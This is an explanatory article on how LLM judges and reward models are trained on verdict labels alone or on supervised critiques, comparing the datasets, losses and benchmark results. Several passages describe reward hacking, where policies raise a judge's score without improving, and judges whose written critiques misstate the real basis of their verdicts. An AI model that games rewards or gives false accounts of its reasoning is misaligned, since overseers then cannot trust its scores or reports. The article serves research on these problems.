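# Training judge models on verdict labels alone or with supervised critiques

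## What a judge model is and what it can be trained on

A judge model, or judge for short, is a language model trained to evaluate the answers of other language models. Papers also use the names "evaluator" and "reward model". A judge either picks the better of two answers to a question or scores a single answer, and this choice or score is its verdict. Many judges write out reasons before the verdict, which are called the critique (or "rationale" in some papers).

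A general-purpose model can act as a judge with no extra training. A developer puts the question, the answers and some criteria into a prompt and asks for a verdict. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes this practice, known as LLM-as-a-Judge, from the trained reward model, whose criteria come from its training data rather than a prompt. A typical example in that data contains a question, two answers and a verdict label, which records the answer that a person, or sometimes another model, preferred. Training treats the label as correct even when it is wrong. Most datasets leave out why the annotator preferred one answer, and several research groups set out in 2026 to measure what a judge loses when it is trained without those reasons.

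### What judges are used for

To compare two models, developers run both on the same prompts, have a judge compare each pair of answers, and report how often each model wins. The benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval work this way. Judges are also used in best-of-n selection, where one model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes another use, revision, in which the judge's feedback goes back to the model for another attempt.

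Judges matter most, though, in training, where their verdicts serve as rewards. They can score qualities that no program can check, such as whether a condolence letter is good. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes using automatic checkers to supply the reward for logic, code and instruction following, and a judge to supply it for tasks whose answers nobody can check mechanically. The model that learns from the judge's scores is called the policy.

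A policy can learn to raise the judge's score without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with ordinary judges earned ever higher rewards from the training judge, while their scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge began to fall. Training against a judge can also cause faults that the judge's scores fail to penalize. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the report on a model for Indian languages, found that on tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% after training against a judge. The policy often copied the Indian-language source text instead.

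A judge can be adequate for one of these uses and poor at another. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all answers, the scores correlated moderately (0.47) with the reference scores. Within a single prompt the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the top-scored answer captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, because the judge and the reference both gave all the answers low scores on some prompts and high scores on others. Such a judge is tolerable for ranking two models by their averages over thousands of prompts, but of little help in choosing among four answers to one prompt.

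### Single scores and pairwise choices

Verdicts come in two main formats. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, and a pairwise judge sees two answers together and names the better one. Some judges rank a longer list, but this is less common. Pointwise scores are convenient because developers can sort any number of answers by them and training algorithms can use them directly as rewards. Their weakness is that answers can tie. In the experiment above, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 whole numbers available.

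Landesberg measured the effect of the format by having GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly. Direct comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible gain over random choice, up from 21.1% with separate scores. GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had scored the same. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference did not, direct comparison nearly always produced a decision, and 78.5% of those decisions were right. The results for both formats are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg also found that the advantage did not always carry over to choosing among four answers with a fixed number of judge calls. Comparing every pair takes six calls, while scoring each answer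 takes four, and the gap widens quickly as answers are added.

Reinforcement learning complicates the choice because the algorithm needs a number for each answer, and a pairwise judge only picks a winner. Developers have found ways around this. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* compares every answer with the same reference answer, so the results are comparable. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reasons over two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score along with a forced ranking.

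### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs only a number. To build one, developers add a small output layer, often called a value head, to a language model to turn its internal state into a score. They then train the model on preference pairs, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's. The model takes little compute to run, but scores of 3.1 and 2.4 don't show why one answer rated higher than the other.

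The term "generative reward model" usually means a language model that writes a critique before its verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also applies the term to models that only assign a probability to a verdict word and write no critique. For training purposes, those models belong with the scalar kind, so "generative" below means a judge that writes its reasons. Wu describes hybrid "semi-scalar" models with one output layer for a score and another for a critique.

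Writing a critique does not by itself make a judge more accurate. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists results for six scalar and eight generative judges from earlier work on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Both consist of answers whose ranking is known, and RM-Bench is designed to detect judges that style can sway. The scalar judges did better on RewardBench, with accuracies from 82.8% to 93.8% against 78.3% to 85.7% for the generative judges, but the generative judges did better on RM-Bench, with 66.2% to 74.4% against 52.5% to 68.3%. The comparison is rough because the judges had different training data and the scalar ones had up to 70 billion parameters, while the generative ones had at most 8 billion. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that scalar judges rely more on style.

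### Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning

Three training methods recur in work on judges, and developers apply all of them to policies as well.

Supervised fine-tuning uses inputs paired with the outputs the model should produce. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the output more probable. For a judge, the output may be a verdict alone or a critique that ends with a verdict.

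Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, with one output in each pair marked as better. Training makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model, and needs no separate reward model. To train a judge this way, a developer might pair a critique that ends in the labelled verdict with a critique of the same answers that ends in the opposite verdict.

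Reinforcement learning trains a model on outputs it samples itself, called rollouts, so it needs no finished output to imitate. A reward function assigns each rollout a number, and training makes the rollouts with high rewards more probable. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the variant that most recent judges use, a reward counts as high if it is above the average for rollouts from the same input.

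*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a rough progression in how developers have built judges that write critiques. They first prompted models to act as judges, then fine-tuned them or applied DPO, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can compute. For a judge, that reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not.

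### Three training situations

The training method matters less here than what the training signal depends on, and there are three cases to keep apart.

In the simplest case, the judge learns from verdict labels alone and writes no critique. Developers train scalar reward models this way. The judge may learn a shortcut, such as favoring longer answers because they tend to win, and its output won't reveal this. However, the output also contains no explanation that could misrepresent how the judge reached its verdict.

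In another case the judge does write a critique, but training compares only the verdict with the label, so the critique's content doesn't affect the reward. Chen and colleagues split an evaluation into three decisions: which criteria matter, how the two answers compare on each criterion, and how to combine those comparisons into a preference. A verdict label bears directly only on the last. Suppose a judge settles on answer A because it is longer, then lists five sensible criteria and marks A as the winner on each. If the label is A, the judge receives full reward, even if B was plainly better on two of the five. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the judge can turn the shortcut itself into a plausible criterion, so that the critique presents length as a standard of quality.

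Scalar judges and judges that write unsupervised critiques are both trained on verdict labels alone, but they fail differently. A scalar judge can be wrong or can be right by luck, and a developer finds out by testing its verdicts. A judge that writes unsupervised critiques can fail in those ways too, and can also give a false account of why it reached a correct verdict. That account misleads anyone who relies on it to audit the judge or revise an answer. However, a written critique can at least be inspected.

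In the remaining case, critique supervision, the training signal depends on what the critique contains. The judge may learn to imitate a stronger model's critiques, or it may receive a reward when its own critique passes some test of quality. In *RightDiff*, for instance, a second model compares the judge's list of differences with a reference list, and a correct verdict receives little reward if the lists do not match.

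More than one of these situations can apply to the same judge. Chen and colleagues first fine-tune theirs on critiques from a much larger model, keeping only critiques whose verdict agrees with the label, and then apply reinforcement learning. If the reward in the second stage depended only on the verdict, the judge would have had critique supervision only in the first. For any trained judge, it therefore helps to know which stage shaped its critiques and whether a later stage could have undone that effect.

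### Two judges and an advertisement

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example of the difference. A user asked for powerful advertisements for something called Tips, based on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offered four slogans, each followed by two hashtags. Answer B offered three slogans under the heading "Tips Ads (Under 100 Characters)", each with a label such as "Benefit-focused".

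Human experts preferred B for three reasons. B names the product and keeps to the limit of 100 characters, while A does neither. A also uses hashtags, which the experts thought wrong for an advertisement. Their one reservation was that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and the stronger o3, judged the same pair and both chose B, but their critiques were largely different. The reasons o3-mini gave included that B labels its slogans "Under 100 Characters" while A doesn't mention the count, that B's emoji add appeal, and that B labels its options clearly. None of these matches the experts' four points. The first comes closest, but o3-mini credited B for claiming to meet the limit without checking whether either answer did. The o3 critique made three of the experts' points: A exceeds the limit, A omits the name Tips, and B drops the "in advance"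 wording but does better on the constraints that matter more. It missed the point about hashtags.

The check that o3-mini skipped takes some care. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters with their hashtags, the longest at 120, but all four fit without them. The user also never said whether the limit was in characters or words. To check the slogans carefully, a judge has to decide what the limit covers and then count, but it can reach the same verdict just by reading B's heading.

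Suppose this pair were a training example with B as its label. A scalar judge would learn to score B above A, but it could learn this from any difference between the two texts, such as the product name, the length, the bold headings or the emoji. A critique-writing judge rewarded only for its verdict would receive the same reward for o3-mini's critique as for o3's, so training would reinforce them equally. Only a training signal that took the experts' points into account could favour o3's critique, and Wang and colleagues go on to train judges with a reward of that kind.

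However, rewarding critiques for being true would not be enough. B does state that its slogans are under 100 characters, and its options are labeled. The main problem with o3-mini's critique is that its observations have little to do with what the user asked for, and a fact-checker would not catch that.

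## Training on verdict labels alone

### Why most preference data has no critiques

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in April 2022, was one of the first general-purpose preference datasets. Its annotators compared two answers and recorded which one they preferred. Later datasets improved on its prompts, answers and annotators, but most still record only the preference. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, this is because human critiques are expensive and good ones are hard to get.

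Verdict labels take less work to produce than critiques, because an annotator who writes a critique must also work out the reasons for the choice and put them into words. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a judge for arguments in philosophy and similar fields, says that writing out model reasoning is much more demanding for experts than giving a rating.

Critiques are also harder to check than choices. To check a choice, developers can ask several people which answer is better and count how many agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.89 between annotators (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), after dropping outlying annotations and the most divisive pairs. Critiques have no equally simple measure, because two careful annotators may notice different faults in the same answer without either being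 wrong.

For a long time, developers also had little use for critiques. The standard way to train a reward model requires only a label showing which answer won, and benchmarks score only the judge's choice. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most test items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the judge gets full credit for ranking the correct one first, even if its reason is bad.

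Some labels have no reasons to collect because they come from a model that outputs scores. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a dataset of 81,973 pairs from seven public sources. People labelled about 17% of the pairs, and GPT-4 labelled about 10%. ArmoRM, itself a reward model, labelled the rest, nearly three-quarters. It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected answers.

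### HelpSteer3, a dataset with written feedback

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is an exception. The researchers took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different models answer each one. Three to five annotators then wrote feedback on both answers. Each piece of feedback had to be 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, and open with a set phrase that rated the answer on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators could look things up online but could not use language models. More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries took part, and those who worked on science or coding prompts needed a relevant degree or work experience.

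The team kept the three pieces of feedback whose ratings agreed most, and discarded the case if even those three ratings were far apart. That left feedback on 81,642 answers, with an average length of 438 characters, or roughly 70 words. The filter compares only ratings, so it would keep feedback from three annotators who found an answer "mostly helpful" for incompatible reasons.

The companion dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 pairs. Annotators chose the better answer in each pair, rated it slightly better, better or much better, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. HelpSteer3 thus has two kinds of critique, a longer one about a single answer and a short one comparing two. Both can be used to supervise a judge's reasons, but NVIDIA trained its scalar reward models on the pairs using only the choices.

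### Learning a score from pairs

A scalar judge scores an answer in a single forward pass, which means it processes the text once and generates nothing. To train it on pairs of answers, developers can use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the two scores into a prediction about which answer people prefer.

Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. The probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If the judge gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, d is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave the labelled answer. If the label is A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the label is B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which raises the labelled answer's score relative to the other answer's.

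The strength of this push on the gap is one minus the probability of the labelled answer. In the example, it is 0.27 for a label of A and 0.73 for a label of B. If the judge already correctly puts A three points above B, a correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.05, while a wrong label pushes in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.95. Wrong labels therefore do the most harm on pairs that the judge confidently gets right, which is one reason developers spend so much effort on cleaning labels.

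*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that only the gap between the two scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability and loss as scores of 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. The loss also treats narrow and overwhelming wins alike. The HelpSteer3-Preference team used a scaled version that gives strong preferences more weight, while the Skywork team tried several alternatives and found that the plain loss worked best.

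### Learning a one-word verdict

The other procedure leaves the language model's architecture unchanged. The prompt contains the question and both answers, and the model must reply with a single token, A or B. Supervised fine-tuning makes the labelled letter more probable. If the model gives that letter a probability of 60%, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 100%.

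This judge reads the two answers side by side, which a scalar judge never does, so its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. To deal with this, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) showed every pair in both orders in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, which made 42,000 examples when shown in both orders. On new pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time.

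*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two procedures. Its judge also answers with one letter, but the training loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the two letters' probabilities. A second term penalizes the model for giving probability to any other token. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the Bradley-Terry term cannot fall below 0.31, the value in the example above, even when the judge is certain and correct.

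### The case for labels

The strongest argument for training on labels alone is that it allows much larger datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of scalar judges on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss. Commissioning critiques for that many pairs would be infeasible.

However, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on a judge trained on the small starting set alone. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

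Annotators with better reasons for their verdicts produced better labels, which improved the judge trained on them. In one experiment, labels from annotators who read only the conversation and the two answers raised the judge's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. Labels from annotators who also had a model-written list of the qualities to look for in that case raised it by 1.1 points. Labels made under a full protocol, with search engines and other tools for checking claims, raised it by 3.2. The judge never saw the lists or the searches, so it benefited from them only through the labels.

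A judge trained on labels alone also takes less compute to run. HelpSteer3-Preference estimates that a judge that writes critiques needs more than 100 times as much compute per evaluation as a scalar judge, because it generates hundreds of tokens. The extra compute is a serious burden during reinforcement learning, where the judge has to score every rollout.

Training on verdict labels alone also exposes a judge to fewer of its teacher's errors. A judge that learns by imitating the teacher's critiques also learns the false claims and bad arguments in them. With labels alone, a faulty reason can do harm only if it leads the teacher to a wrong or skewed choice.

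However, skewed choices are fairly common. HelpSteer3-Preference trained two scalar judges from the same model, one on its English data and one on its multilingual data. Both judges scored about 85% when the correct and flawed answers were both short. When the flawed answer was longer, the multilingual judge fell to 78.3% and the English judge to 59.8%. The training method was the same, so the English judge's stronger preference for longer answers must have come from its data.

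### Where scalar judges stand on benchmarks

The best scalar judges have done very well on accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' published RewardBench 2 ranking, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 came first with 84.1%, ahead of LMUnit, a language-model judge nine times its size (82.1%), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%). Liu and colleagues report 86.5% for a variant also trained on pairs whose original labels they had judged wrong and reversed.

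The same two models score 92.8% and 96.0% on RM-Bench, which is designed to detect judges that are swayed by style. In September 2026 they still had the highest scores in the RM-Bench table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The comparison by Chen and colleagues leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. In that comparison, no scalar judge exceeded 68.3% on RM-Bench, and their own critique-writing judge had the highest average. Scalar judges can evidently learn to resist the influence of style if the labels are good enough.

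The general-purpose models in the RewardBench 2 ranking date from the first half of 2025, and today's are far stronger. Stanford AIMS Lab, whose *Reward Modeling* page lists RewardBench 2 results for 188 entries, does not consider the benchmark saturated, so the order could still change. The base model also makes a large difference. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge built on Qwen3 instead of Llama 3.1 learned from the same 26 million pairs but reached only 82.6% on RM-Bench.

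On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the best Skywork judge averaged 83.4%, compared with 86.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. The Skywork judge scored much higher on knowledge (79.9% against 67.5%) but lower on reasoning (78.6% against 89.8%) and coding (85.7% against 100%). It also trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics on RewardBench 2 (83.1% against 89.8%). A judge may be able to recognize a false statement in a single pass, but it often has to work through a solution to find a bug or an invalid step.

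### A judge that rates arguments in a single pass

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether philosophy belongs, as one might expect, with the reasoning tasks, where a judge has to think before it can assess anything. The judge rates critiques of arguments in areas such as decision theory and AI safety strategy, and its training labels are ratings by human experts. It writes no critiques itself. The experts left few written comments, so the data contained little reasoning to imitate.

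The judge is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. It has to answer with one digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. The rating can therefore fall between whole numbers, and it isn't affected by the randomness of sampling. The developers trained the model to reproduce a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so the penalty is larger for digits further from that rating. They didn't train on the average directly because a judge could then match an expert rating of 4.5 by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

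Before any training, this model ranked only slightly better when it wrote out its reasoning. Its ranking error was 0.108 in a single pass and 0.100 with written reasoning over three samples. Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.8 improved more, from 0.065 to 0.050.

Training then improved the single-pass judge on all five train/test splits and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, which was allowed to reason. A longer run on one split cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053 with only 262 training examples. Most of the gain came on bad model-written critiques. On one test set, the untrained judge scored 29% of these at least 0.9 out of 1, and the trained judge scored none that high.

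That result may only mean that the judge learned to mark down text that sounds machine-written. To test this, the developers reworded the critiques and also translated them into Mandarin. The improvement survived the rewording. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits, but in the longer run its Mandarin error fell from 0.098 to 0.055, almost as large a drop as in English. Memorized phrases can't explain this, but the judge could still be relying on a cue that survives translation, such as how confidently a critique states its conclusion. The developers expect reward hacking to be a major problem if anyone trains a policy against the judge.

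### What written reasoning adds

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, take a much less favourable view of judges that answer directly. They prompted three small Qwen 3 models to judge the pairs in RewardBench, with reasoning mode on or off. The results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, were as follows.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Compute relative to no reasoning |
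|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Reasoning gained an average of 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the compute. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt gained only 4.5 points and used 8.2 times the compute. Reasoning also made the verdicts more consistent. When the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without.

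The benefit of reasoning had limits. In the safety category, a detailed rubric without reasoning scored 95.3%, higher than reasoning did, probably because safety judgments depend on a policy that the model has to be told. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on Chat Hard in both modes, which is worse than guessing.

The compute figures differ from HelpSteer3-Preference's estimate of more than 100 times because the two measure different things. That estimate compares the number of tokens generated. Jayarao and colleagues count all arithmetic, including processing the prompt, which is why seven examples take so much compute. Processing the prompt is a large share of a judge's total compute, so generating a few hundred extra tokens less than doubles it. Those tokens may still add a good deal of waiting time, because a model generates tokens one after another but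 can process a prompt all at once.

The larger problem with using this study against label training is that nobody had trained its models as judges. Switching off reasoning in a model built to reason doesn't test what a judge can learn from millions of labels. The study does agree with the JudgeBench results that reasoning helps mainly in problems that take several steps to solve.

In a fairer test, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples to give one-letter verdicts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason first. Its accuracy averaged 77.6% for immediate verdicts and 84.2% with reasoning across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The one-letter training helped, since a judge trained only with reinforcement learning scored 1.7 to 4.8 points lower on each benchmark. Raychev and colleagues also found reasoning judges more accurate at every size they tried, although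 the ranking often reversed when they used the judges to train policies.

HelpSteer3-Preference reports a smaller difference. Its best scalar judges reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, while its best critique-writing judges reached 84.2% and 75.1%. The critique-writing judges started from a different model, with 49 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing critiques.

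The Skywork judge built on the same Qwen3-8B model averages 83.2% on the three benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used, one point below their reasoning judge, but it was trained on 26 million pairs, more than a thousand times as many as theirs. Reasoning before the verdict made up for that difference in data. The labels were still the only supervision, because the reward in Wu and colleagues' reinforcement learning depended only on the verdict and its format.

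## Training on critiques written by a stronger model

A developer whose data contains only verdicts can have a stronger model, the teacher, supply the reasons by critiquing each training example. The judge then learns through supervised fine-tuning to produce the same critique and verdict. Teacher critiques are cheap. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) paid about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or four cents each.

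The steps are much the same in every project. The developer chooses a teacher model, decides whether to show it the verdict label, samples critiques from it, discards those that reach the wrong verdict, and fine-tunes the judge on the rest.

### Choosing the teacher and what to show it

The judge imitates whatever the teacher writes, so developers usually pick the strongest model they can afford and are allowed to use. In 2023 that was GPT-4. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to teach judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

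Some developers show the teacher the label. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to justify why the labelled answer was better, then attached the label to the justification. This yields a critique for every example, including those the teacher would have got wrong. However, the critique's agreement with the label is no longer evidence of its quality. A teacher told that B won will argue for B even if it can't identify why B won, or if the label is a mistake. In the advertisement example, it could have praised B's heading and emoji, as o3-mini did, without counting the characters.

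Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem at DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They trained a judge on its own critiques rather than a teacher's, and for some critiques they included the best answer in the prompt as a hint. The judge sometimes took shortcuts in the hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, as one would expect, because a model that has been told which solution is correct doesn't need to work through either.

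When the teacher doesn't see the label, its agreement with the label is some evidence that it understood the example, but a guess between two responses is also right half the time. If a teacher understands 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40, about 80 of its critiques will match the label, and about 20 of those will come from guesses.

The other drawback is that the filter removes hard cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that their untrained judge rarely reached the correct verdict on some examples within the attempts allowed, so they tried hints. A dataset filtered this way leans toward examples on which the judge needs the least help, but the filter also removes some mislabeled examples.

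A compromise is to give the teacher some help without telling it the verdict. For *CriticEval*, a benchmark of how well models write critiques, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo the correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, because solutions to these were especially hard to critique. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 reference answers, it changed its scores and judgments on most examples.

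In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) wrote 332 criteria covering 58 kinds of task. They showed GPT-4 the relevant ones to help it write critiques for training their judge, Auto-J. They left the criteria out of Auto-J's own input because early versions that received them often just paraphrased them.

### Sampling and discarding critiques

Sampling several critiques per example keeps some hard cases in the training data, since only one critique has to reach the labelled verdict. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight. But more samples also make a match by chance more likely. If a teacher guesses independently between two verdicts each time, at least one of eight guesses will match the label 99.6% of the time. Samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure is lower, but filtering by verdict still becomes a weaker test of understanding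 as the number of samples grows.

Some developers also discard examples that are too easy. Liu, Wang and colleagues dropped examples where every sampled critique reached the right verdict. *EQA-RM* (2025), which describes a judge for a visual question-answering task, uses a similar rule.

None of these filters tests the reasons in a critique. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a study of systems that predict which item a user will choose next, describes a filter that tries to. Because a plausible rationale may provide little evidence for the right prediction, the developers use a scoring model to measure how probable the correct item is with and without the rationale. They reject rationales that don't raise the probability. The same test would need care with judges, because a critique that repeatedly calls answer A superior makes the verdict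 A more probable whether or not its reasons are sound.

### Fine-tuning on the critique and the verdict

Fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so if a critique has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, almost all of the loss comes from the critique. The judge is therefore trained mostly to imitate the wording of the teacher's critiques and only a little to predict which answer won.

Zhang and colleagues strengthened the second lesson without improving the critiques. They gave the labels more weight by adding a loss on the verdict token, which trains the judge until the correct verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. Their 7-billion-parameter judge's average score on four benchmarks rose from 69.9 to 72.1, mostly because its score on one of them, RMB, rose from 68.1 to 73.9. Two other losses on the same token made almost no difference to the average.

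Developers also have to decide whether the critique or the verdict comes first. JudgeLM, built by Zhu and colleagues, gives its scores before its reasons, so the reasons cannot affect the scores. Users can therefore skip the reasons, which cuts the time to judge 5,000 pairs on eight GPUs from 50 minutes to 3. In a small test with 3,500 training examples, the order hardly affected agreement with GPT-4 (75.9% with scores first, 75.5% with reasons first), but writing the reasons first reduced the judge's bias towards whichever answer it read first.

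Showing each pair in both orders also works with critiques, as long as developers swap the critique's references to the answers too. In the same small test, showing both orders raised the share of verdicts unaffected by answer order from 73.5% to 78.9%.

### Three judges from October 2023

Three papers from October 2023 show how much early uses of the method varied. For *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), the researchers wrote 50 scoring rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20,000 instructions to suit the rubrics and, for each instruction, five answers with matching feedback, one meant to earn each score from 1 to 5. All 100,000 critiques are therefore conditioned on a label, and that label is the score GPT-4 was asked to aim for, not a measurement of the answer.

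When the resulting 13-billion-parameter judge had a rubric and a reference answer, its scores across 45 rubrics had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Human readers preferred its feedback to GPT-4's in 58.7% of comparisons.

Li and colleagues instead took pairs that people had already labelled, had GPT-4 judge them without seeing the labels, and discarded the critiques whose verdicts disagreed with the labels. They wanted up to 100 pairs for each of 58 kinds of task, or 5,800 in all, but ended with 3,436 because many kinds had too few usable pairs. Their judge model, Auto-J, agreed with people on 55.0% of test pairs, and GPT-4 agreed on 62.3%. These figures are low partly because ties were possible and a verdict counted only if it was the same with the two responses in either order.

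They also ran one of the earliest direct comparisons between labels and critiques by training two more judges on the same pairs, one that gave only a verdict and one that gave only a scalar score. All three judges agreed with people on between 54.5% and 55.0% of the 1,392 test pairs, a difference well within chance. Learning to write GPT-4's critiques did not improve the verdicts. The two comparison judges benefited indirectly from GPT-4, though, because its disagreements had already been used to remove doubtful pairs from their data.

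Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on verdicts and reasons from GPT-4, with no human labels. The size of the judge mattered more than the amount of data. A 33-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of test pairs, compared with 83.7% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 100,000 examples.

### CompassJudger-2 and other recent judges

By 2025 developers had many old critiques, a lot of them written by models they no longer trusted. Zhang and colleagues split public judging data into judgments from before and after October 2024. A teacher model rewrote the older judgments, and the team kept a rewrite only if its verdict matched the human label. For datasets with only labels, the teacher wrote new critiques covering what the user wanted, the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, and the reasons for the choice. The teacher also graded answers to standard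 test questions, where the team could check its grades against the answer key.

The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 72.1 on the four benchmarks, against 57.3 for the model it started from. The 32-billion-parameter judge improved much less, from 70.9 to 73.3. A likely reason is that the larger model was already closer to its 72-billion-parameter teacher, which belongs to the same family.

Training on teacher critiques is now often only the first stage, followed by reinforcement learning. Chen, Li and colleagues used just 8,700 critiques, then switched to reinforcement learning because judges trained only to imitate critiques tend to overfit to patterns in the teacher's text. The 2026 judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* also went through both stages. A later section compares this two-stage training with reinforcement learning alone.

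### What a critique is worth

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of teacher matters. The judge is a scalar reward model that takes the teacher's critiques as input but does not learn to write them. The researchers trained it on 5,000 human-labelled pairs of answers. For each answer, the teacher wrote a short paragraph on its helpfulness and correctness without seeing the label or the other answer in the pair. The researchers attached each critique to its answer and did not filter the critiques for quality. During testing, the judge also received critiques from the same teacher.

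The experiments covered six teachers and three starting models for the judge. Two of the starting models, LLaMA2-7B and Command-35B, were base models, trained only to continue text. The third, Command R, is a further-trained version of Command-35B that had already learned from a large amount of preference data. The table gives the unweighted average of accuracy on five test sets, PandaLM and the four categories of RewardBench. Guessing would score 50%.

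| Teacher | LLaMA2-7B judge | Command-35B judge | Command R judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 52.5% | 68.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 45.5% | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Command R | 47.5% | 56.1% | 63.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 55.3% | 59.8% |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 50.1% | 56.3% | 62.8% |
| Command R+ | 51.4% | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.9% | 64.5% | 66.6% |

GPT-4-Turbo was the best teacher for all three judges. Of the four RewardBench categories, its critiques helped the two base models most on reasoning, raising the LLaMA2-7B judge's score from 54.5% to 75.0% and the Command-35B judge's from 71.8% to 85.3%.

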